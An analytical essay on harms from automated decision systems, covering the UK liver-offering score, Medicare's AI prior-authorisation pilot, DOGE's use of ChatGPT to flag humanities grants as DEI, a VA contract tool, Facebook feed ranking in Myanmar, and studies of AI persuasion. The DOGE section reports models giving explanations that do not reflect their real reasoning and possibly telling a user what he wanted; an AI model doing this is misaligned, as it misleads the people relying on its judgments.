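NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Early evidence supports the second claim. Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from the day of joining the list improved, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Older patients received a larger share of the livers, and the death rate on the list became about the same at every age. This suggests that older patients had been dying more often before. If so, the longer waits of younger patients allowed a real improvement for older ones. Even at equal death rates, though, younger patients lose more, because someone who dies at 30 loses more years of life than someone who dies at 62.

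The longer record is less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) shows that before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, so the score may not have caused the bad years. The good years can't be attributed to the score alone, because the authority began sharing livers nationally on the day it introduced the score. A national ranking by urgency alone might have saved as many people.

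The authority put the scheme under review. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent experts to check the calculation, for quality of life to be counted, and for the weight given to age to be reviewed. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a chronic bile duct disease. Some of them describe their time on the list as "years lost". According to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*, the official review recommended scoring patients by need and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. As of July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still presented the benefit score as its way of matching livers to patients.

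### Telling a defensible loss from a defect

If twelve people will die without a liver and only ten livers arrive in time, two people die under any rule, including a lottery. A new rule can save a particular patient only by passing over somebody else. The score therefore did not necessarily wrong a young woman by leaving her waiting.

A loss is defensible if the authority can give the person a reason that follows from an aim it has openly adopted, and if the facts behind that reason are correct. The lower ranking of cancer patients did not meet the second condition, because it relied on a model's false prediction that a tumour would help them survive. No aim that the authority had considered could justify ranking them lower for that reason.

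The case of patient A is harder. The authority's stated aims are to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the list. Passing over A is a defect by the first aim, since she would gain far more years than B. The designers stopped at five years because they lacked longer data, but that does not justify preferring B. B should go first by the second aim, because he is closer to death and A is more likely to survive until the next liver arrives. This justifies passing over A only if she can reach the top of the list as she gets sicker. If Trivedi is right that someone her age never can, the rule is defective by both aims.

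People chose the aims and the cut-off, and the shortage made the choice painful. Faults in the computer system seem to have played a small part. For eight days in September 2019, an untested change affected how many patients appeared on the list for named offers, and staff then removed the change.

The supply of livers for transplant could also grow. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2025, surgeons transplanted only 309 of the 727 livers donated after the donor's heart had stopped. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, has issued a draft recommendation for a technique that preserves such livers inside the donor's body. NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that wider use of the technique could allow about 150 more transplants a year. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults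 were waiting for a liver.

The authority has recently changed a similar rule for hearts. Children used to rank behind adults when a donor was 16 or older, and they waited five times as long. After pressure from doctors and families, the authority announced in December 2026 that children would get much higher priority, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The authority also owes an explanation to the adults who will now wait longer.

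### Medicare contractors paid from the savings

In an American programme that began in January 2026, a contract sets the doubtful objective. Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients in its traditional plan. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, it now requires approval for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies, one for each state, use AI to check requests against Medicare's existing rules. Doctors can skip the request, but the company reviews the treatment afterwards and may recommend that Medicare refuse to pay.

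Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports that the companies receive a percentage of the savings from "averted wasteful, inappropriate care". Suppose, for illustration, that a company keeps 10% and refuses a $1,000 injection. It earns $100 whether or not the patient needed the injection, unless someone discovers the mistake. The payment model uses money saved as a proxy for waste prevented, much as the hospital score used medical spending as a proxy for illness. When a patient does not get needed care, the first measure counts that as waste prevented and the second counts it as less illness.

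Medicare had reason to look for waste. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the research organisation KFF that put the cost of the selected services at $12.3 billion in 2024. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, made up 83% of that, and their average price per service had risen ninefold in five years. The programme excludes emergencies and treatments where a delay would put the patient at substantial risk.

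The first careful measurement of the pilot's effects appeared in October. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes how Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it, to remove changes that happened everywhere. Relative to the other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other selected services by 19.5%, or about 16% overall. The approval requirement probably caused the drop, because services that did not need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

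The study does not show whether patients lost useless treatment or care they needed, which Neprash called "the key question". It also measured the effect of the whole programme, including the paperwork and delays, rather than the AI alone. Requiring approval from human reviewers might have reduced treatment by a similar amount. A 16% fall in treatments also does not mean a 16% saving, because spinal injections made up roughly 70% of the treatments in the study, while most of the money had been going on skin substitutes.

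Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours each way every quarter for an injection for his back pain. In February his clinic told him on arrival that he needed approval, so he had to make the trip again, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* quotes Washington doctors who describe blanket denials and patients left in pain. These accounts come from people with complaints, so they can't establish how common such cases are.

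The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, says that AI never makes the final decision to refuse payment, because a licensed clinician has to recommend any refusal. Abe Sutton, who directs the centre running the programme, said it aimed "to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". Mehmet Oz, the agency's head, said before the launch that the purpose was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors. One contractor, Cohere Health in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of Texas requests succeeded at the first attempt. Cohere's claim and this estimate can both be true if the software approves the easy requests and people turn down many of the others.

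The agency's records show that appropriate care was delayed. In the first three months it demanded explanations or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to obtain the documents. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that the agency later ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, to submit a plan after the company missed its deadlines for reviewing requests. More than 60 members of Congress have asked the agency to commit to ending the programme by the end of 2026, five years early.

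The agency could answer Neprash's question by having clinicians who get no share of the savings review a random sample of approved and refused requests, without knowing which had been approved. If it paid the companies according to how often those clinicians agreed with their decisions, a wrongful refusal would cost a company money.

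## ChatGPT and the cancelled American humanities grants

The hospital and transplant scores each predicted a defined quantity, even if it was the wrong one. In March 2025 an official at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created that January, asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to judge grants by a term he had not defined. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum exhibits. In the first three days of April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs how DOGE chose the grants from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

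### From a short description to a cancellation letter

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose name for efforts to include people from groups that have faced exclusion. The endowment's staff reviewed the grants awarded since Joe Biden became president in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable.

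Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. Neither had previously worked in government or assessed a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Once he had the staff's ratings, he began looking for more grants to cancel among those rated not applicable.

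Fox submitted the short description of each grant to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and start with yes or no, then give a brief explanation. His spreadsheet of these queries has more than 1,100 rows. He copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged the results with the staff's ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites.

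Fox sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald objected that nothing justified cancelling a grant whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, but conceded "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent most of the letters on 2 April from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

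One version of the letter gave several general reasons for the cancellation, including that the endowment was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and claimed that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notice. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a grantee could not have learned from it that ChatGPT had misread her project, and she had no specific mistake to dispute.

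DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. It spared about 40 Biden-era grants, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

### Why the answers were unreliable

Fox testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI". One grant he submitted was for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. ChatGPT classified the grant as DEI, saying that the book explored these writers' engagement with the Holocaust and highlighted "themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience". This answer is wrong if DEI means policies for including people in a workplace or university, but right if it means any work about a minority. Nobody could have measured how often ChatGPT was wrong without first choosing a definition.

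ChatGPT summarized the anthology accurately but didn't explain why such a book counts as DEI. Other explanations had the same gap. ChatGPT marked a scholarly edition of ancient Rome's surviving inscribed laws as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and a history of the plastics industry because the industry had influenced city officials.

A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about 20 words, too few to weigh arguments for and against. The prompt also asked for the verdict first, so the explanation may have been a justification written afterwards. A language model produces text in order, so unless it reasons before it replies, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. Even a longer explanation can mislead. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct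 answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

The short descriptions also made the model more likely to react to single words. ChatGPT marked a whaling museum's grant for a pavilion with a whale skeleton as DEI because the museum promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. Applicants had good reason to use such words, since the law that created the endowment directs it to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". The full application would have shown what the money was for. Outside experts, the endowment's own staff and an advisory council normally examine a proposal before the endowment awards a grant.

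The model's answers about two grants for veterans suggest that it was reacting to the mention of an ethnic group. It answered yes for a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. The explanation it gave for the second answer was that the programme "focuses on veterans", which was also true of the first. The descriptions differed in other ways too, so the pair isn't a controlled test. Fox could have run one by changing only the ethnic group in a description and resubmitting it.

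McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. Language models do tend to agree with their users, but she did not test this explanation, and the model sometimes answered no. The words "relate at all" are enough to explain many of the yes answers, because almost any work of history has some connection to a group of people.

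Using the model on grants that staff had already cleared made its flags less reliable. If few of those grants really concerned DEI, even a fairly accurate model would be wrong about most of the grants it flagged, as happens in checks for rare fraud. Fox did not check whether staff had wrongly flagged other grants, so this second check could only add grants to the list.

The true error rate is unknown. McMahon chose her examples to show how incoherent the results were, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,057 marked grants were equally absurd. To estimate the rate, DOGE could have written down a definition and compared the model's answers with those of experienced grant officers on a random sample. It could also have reworded the prompt to see how many answers changed. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues,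 2023) found that trivial changes in layout could shift one small model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but an agency can't know how sensitive its own system is without testing it.

### The ruling

McMahon found three legal violations. The first was of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but when it funds private people's scholarship, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint. The government argued that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted this, but noted that Congress had set no limit on DEI for these grants and had asked the endowment to support many of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. She also found that DOGE had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

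Second, DOGE violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to cancel. ChatGPT had applied the label "DEI" to a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence after the American Civil War. When lawyers asked Fox why he agreed, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." Third, DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress had put the endowment's chairman in charge of them, and the decision was not McDonald's, although his name was on the letters.

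The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and spared the grant. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in an official action, they become its own for constitutional purposes, so it could not blame the model as a separate party. The rule would have applied even if staff had been more careful, though they might then have caught the mistake about the Roman laws.

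The lawsuit also brought the use of ChatGPT to light in court. The government first gave McMahon 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After she ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds, but she did not order it to pay the grantees. The humanities organisations that had sued welcomed the ruling in a joint statement, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the White House and the endowment did not immediately comment.

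The government had 60 days to appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The first issue in an appeal would probably be whether McMahon could hear the case. The government argues that grant disputes are contract disputes, which belong in a specialised court for money claims against the government. In a different grant case, another federal appeals court had ruled in 2026 that a district judge who ordered the government to restore access to the money immediately lacked jurisdiction. McMahon said her case was different because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and did not ask her to order payment.

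### Whether the grants would have gone anyway

Most of the grants would probably have been lost without ChatGPT. On the day he met the endowment's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322 million unspent, which he thought the government could "presumably" recover. McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate", as far as possible. DOGE eventually slated about 97% of the grants on its final lists for cancellation, including roughly 420 that it had not marked as DEI, so a grant had little protection even if ChatGPT answered "no" when asked whether it was DEI.

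A "yes" from ChatGPT mattered more because, according to Cavanaugh's testimony, a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep. Without ChatGPT, Fox's keyword search might have missed the anthology of Jewish writers, and a person reading the description might have seen no connection to DEI. McDonald, who wanted to spare some grants, might then have had a stronger case. But he objected to some of the explanations, and DOGE overruled him.

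ChatGPT mainly helped DOGE produce reasons quickly. Two people spending half an hour on each of about 1,100 applications would have needed nearly seven weeks of full-time work, but DOGE sent the cancellation letters three weeks after first meeting with the endowment. Without ChatGPT, it could have cancelled fewer grants, relied on cruder keywords, or openly cancelled nearly everything from the Biden years. McMahon found that cancelling grants for their association with Biden was unconstitutional too, so the last option would have failed in her court. The automated explanations also gave her written evidence, grant by grant, that DOGE was selecting by race, religion and sex.

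### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used language models at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, wrote a program that used a model to classify each contract by whether it was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it (Roberts, Coleman and Umansky, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, ProPublica, 2025).

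Lavingia's instructions were more specific than Fox's. He told the model to spare direct patient care, and to mark contracts that were several steps removed from it, concerned DEI, or covered work that the department's own employees could easily do. But the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and no information about which jobs the employees could take on, so for some contracts it had to guess whether they could do the work.

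The model also misread the contracts' values. It put more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Unlike a judgment about whether a book relates to DEI, these values could be checked against records, and anyone who had checked a few dozen would probably have noticed the problem.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. The department had by then cancelled nearly 600, and ProPublica could identify at least two dozen of those on the tool's list. The department replied that its own employees, including contracting experts, had reviewed contracts before it cancelled them. Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output. If the department's account is right, the tool had much less control over the contracts than ChatGPT had over the humanities grants. The small number of known matches is consistent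 with this account, but the department had not published a full list of its cancellations, so outsiders could not check how often staff had rejected the tool's recommendations.

### What the cancellations cost people

The humanities grants averaged about $70,000, and some grantees had arranged their work around them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor writing a book about a temple theft and the trade in antiquities, says the endowment required her to take a year's leave from her job. DOGE cancelled her $60,000 grant four weeks before it was due to begin. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian, says his grant barred him from teaching while he held it, which left him with no other income. Lee Jasperse lost a whole fellowship because it depended on $30,000 from the endowment. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had already received $50,000 of his $60,000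 grant.

These accounts come from the grantees' lawsuit, but the cancelled payments are easy to verify, and McMahon had ruled earlier that losing a grant was a concrete economic injury. She also listed interrupted research, suspended public programmes and a chilling effect on what scholars write. These harms also affect readers, students and museum visitors, and are much harder to measure. Her order may not even make up the grantees' financial losses, since they might have to file a separate claim for the money in the court that handles contracts.

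There is less evidence of harm to veterans. The cancelled contracts that ProPublica found on the tool's list included one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, one to analyse blood samples for a research project, and one for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Losing these contracts could delay research or let a decline in care go unnoticed, but ProPublica did not link any patient's injury to a cancelled contract.

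## Social media feeds, political violence and voters' opinions

Social media companies use automated systems to choose which posts each person sees and in what order. Most users never notice these choices, known as feed ranking. Ranking doesn't directly deprive anyone of money or care, and people are free to ignore what they see, so any harm comes through what they go on to believe and do. Critics say Facebook's ranking contributed to the mass killing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, in 2017. Experiments on American users have found effects on political opinion that range from nothing measurable to a few percentage points.

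### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens Facebook or X, the software gathers far more posts than she could read, from friends, from accounts she follows and often from strangers. A model that learned from past behaviour estimates how likely she is to react to each post in various ways, for instance by liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. The company gives each kind of reaction a weight, and a post's score is the sum of the probabilities multiplied by their weights:

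score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose the feed has to order a photo of a new village school and a rumour that a man from a religious minority has attacked a local girl. (The weights and probabilities are illustrative.)

| Reaction | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Rumour: chance | Rumour: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 |
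| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Share | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Comment | 15 | 2% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Score | | | 0.65 | | 1.39 |

The feed ranks the rumour first, although she is five times as likely to like the photo as the rumour. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring rumours or even knowing that this one exists. The order depends on the weights. If every reaction counted for one point, the photo would score 0.25 and the rumour 0.21. The formula also treats all comments alike, so a comment calling the rumour a lie raises its score as much as one calling for revenge.

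Facebook has weighted its feed ranking towards posts that provoke strong feelings. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 the company counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It later cut the angry face's weight to zero.

Companies rank posts by predicted reactions because people who react stay longer and see more advertisements. Reactions are a proxy for what people value, much as spending was a proxy for illness in the American hospital score. Ranking can change what people publish as well as what they read, because politicians and page owners learn which posts spread and write more like them.

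### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook spread through Myanmar within a few years, as mobile phones reached people who had little experience of a free press. Most of its users there used little else online. By mid-2018 it had around 20 million users in the country, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights.

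In July 2014, a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay, Myanmar. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. At the time, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) documents repeated warnings from local activists between 2012 and 2017. Some of them travelled to Facebook's headquarters in California and told staff that the company risked contributing to a genocide.

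In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya in Rakhine State. They killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned down hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80% of those living in the north of the state, fled to Bangladesh.

The army also campaigned on Facebook. On 1 September its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his page that the country had "no Rohingya race". Other pages looked like independent news or opinion sites but covertly carried the military's messages. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutors, analysed posts from the second half of 2017 on 43 pages to trace the military's part in spreading hatred. Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing and 19 other people and organisations in August 2018, a year after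 the killings began.

### What three investigations concluded

Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more cautious in its report to the UN Human Rights Council later that year. It called the role of social media "significant", described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. But it did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and called for an independent examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

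Amnesty International went further and concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its ranking and recommendations had actively promoted incitement. Much of Amnesty's evidence comes from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked in 2021. In 2016 the company's researchers wrote that its recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism. According to a 2019 document, recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished. These passages are good evidence that ranking tended to boost hateful posts on the platform as a whole, but they don't measure how much it did so in Myanmar in 2017.

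Amnesty International also reports that in Myanmar, Facebook released a set of stickers with a peace message, which users could post under hate speech to oppose it. According to an activist who had promoted the stickers, the software counted each one as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed the post to more people. In the example above, if stickers counted as comments and raised the chance of a comment from 5% to 8%, the rumour's score would rise from 1.39 to 1.84.

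BSR consulted about 60 people in or concerned with Myanmar and interviewed Facebook's staff. It reached the mildest conclusion, that Facebook neither caused nor contributed to the risk of violence and was only "linked" to it through users who broke the company's rules. Under the UN's principles for business, a company that contributes to an abuse should help to remedy it, while one that is only linked to it has less responsibility.

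Facebook itself ranked the users' posts, so BSR could not reach its conclusion by considering the posts alone. BSR acknowledged that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood" and advised Facebook to research how hate speech was distributed in Myanmar. Without that research, BSR had little basis for ruling out that ranking contributed to the harm.

When it published the assessment, Facebook (2018) agreed that before that year it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that news outlets had reported this as a confession, although the assessment itself gave a different picture.

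### Hosting, failing to remove and recommending

Nobody disputes that Facebook hosted hateful posts. That alone doesn't show what effect its ranking had, because a platform with a chronological feed would also have hosted the general's page, and his followers would have read it.

Facebook's failure to remove such posts is also well documented. In one case, a post denounced a human rights defender as a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the UN mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for his death. The mission's staff reported the post repeatedly, but Facebook's response was slow and ineffective. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook detected only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. That share rose to 52% by the second quarter of 2018, but these percentages exclude hate speech that Facebook didn't remove. The problem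 has persisted. About a decade after the original hate campaigns, Human Rights Myanmar monitored platforms for a year and assessed 232 Facebook posts that it considered hate speech.

There is strong evidence that the design of Facebook's system led it to recommend hateful posts, but only weak evidence of how much it did so. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) argued that removing posts would not be enough while ranking promoted those that stirred up anger. A leaked document from July 2019 supports this argument, as it estimated that the company acted against only about 2% of hate speech. If moderators miss 98 of every 100 hateful posts, ranking largely determines how many people see them. But only the company's records could show how many people in Myanmar saw a particular post because of its ranking.

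It is harder still to show that posts led to killings. The UN mission named the army as the main perpetrator and found a degree of coordination possible only under a single command. Soldiers acting on orders would probably have attacked the same villages whatever their feeds showed, and the state had been stigmatising the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. The ranking of posts is more likely to have affected civilians. The mission found that militias, politicians, monks and "militant 'civilian' groups" took part or assisted. People who read daily warnings of a Muslim takeover may also object less to what their army does.

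The Mandalay riots are a clearer case of a post setting off violence, because they quickly followed a specific rumour. Even so, users may have spread the rumour by sharing it with one another, with little help from Facebook's ranking. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Facebook made it easier to incite hatred and neglected clear warnings. Ranking probably increased the audience for incitement, but the evidence does not show that the massacres would have been smaller without it.

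### The lawsuits against Meta

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States and Britain in December 2021. The American class action sought $150 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*. The plaintiffs argued that Facebook, including its recommendation algorithms, was a defective product and that Meta had been negligent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case because they had filed it after a two-year time limit, and she barred them from revising and refiling it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

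On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), it applied Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* quotes Judge Ryan Nelson's view that the allegations centred on the "content of third-party posts". According to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*, the plaintiffs tried unsuccessfully to avoid this immunity by asking the court to apply Myanmar's law.

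Two of the judges added separate opinions. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, notes that the trial judge never mentioned Section 230. Neither court decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence, because the time limit and the immunity each ended the case before trial.

Amnesty International listed the British claim as still active in 2022. It also reports that refugee groups in Bangladesh asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps, and that the company refused.

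### Experiments that change the ranking

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by giving randomly chosen users a differently ordered feed and comparing their opinions with other users'. The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram, with Meta's cooperation, around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months.

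The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abusive language. But according to Bocconi University's summary of the Facebook result, turning off the algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected to the study's timing. They calculated that emergency measures Meta introduced around the election cut the share of misinformation in the ordinary feed by about a quarter. The original researchers had therefore compared chronological feeds with an algorithm that was showing less misinformation than usual. Their result still holds for those three months, but it is weaker evidence about how Facebook's feed affects people at other times. Three months is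 also short, since people form political views over years.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the position of one kind of post rather than switching off the whole algorithm. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and moved them up or down the feed as people browsed. The researchers removed no posts and did not need X's permission.

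Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Northeastern University reports that those who saw more of the hostile posts became about two points cooler on average, and those who saw fewer became about two points warmer. This is good evidence that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, at least over ten days. The study covered only people who read X in a web browser and were willing to install the extension, and it did not measure effects on votes or violence.

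*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment on X's own algorithm, which helps to explain the null result from 2020. The experiment randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable.

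Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. If Facebook works similarly, turning its algorithm off for three months in 2020 could not have revealed the effects of the years it had been on.

Giglietto notes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that self-reported party loyalty did not change, nor did hostility towards the other side. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may respond differently from those who had not. X has changed its algorithm since 2023, and the study does not show that anyone designed the earlier version to favour conservatives.

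### From small average effects to rare violence

As with the Dutch figures on children placed in care, an average can hide severe effects on a few people, and a few people are enough to carry out mob violence. If feed ranking led one user in 10,000 to join an attack and had no effect on anyone else, it would lead 2,000 of 20 million users in Myanmar to do so. An experiment with 5,000 participants would probably include at most one such person.

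These experiments also changed only some people's feeds. An algorithm that ranks everyone's feed for years can affect which rumours neighbours repeat and what politicians find worth posting, and both reach people who never open the app. The American participants also had protections that many Rohingya lacked: other sources of news, moderators who could read their language, and police who would probably have tried to stop a mob.

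But this argument shows only that the experiments could miss serious harm, not that such harm occurred. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the results are just as compatible with one in ten million, which would be two people, or with zero. Showing that Facebook's ranking caused killings in Myanmar would require evidence from places where violence happened.

The best evidence of this kind comes from Germany, where Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when anti-refugee feeling rose on Facebook, attacks on refugees increased most in areas where more people used the platform. This pattern disappeared during major Facebook and internet outages. Local prejudice alone can't easily explain that, because it would have persisted through the outages. However, an outage cuts people off from everything on the platform, including posts that their friends send them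 directly, so the study can't show whether the effect came from how Facebook ranked posts or from its hosting them at all.

### AI systems that argue with voters

A language model can write a message for one reader and adapt it to each of her replies, whereas feed ranking chooses among existing messages. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models were more persuasive in conversation than skilled people with a strong incentive to win.

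In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

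| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

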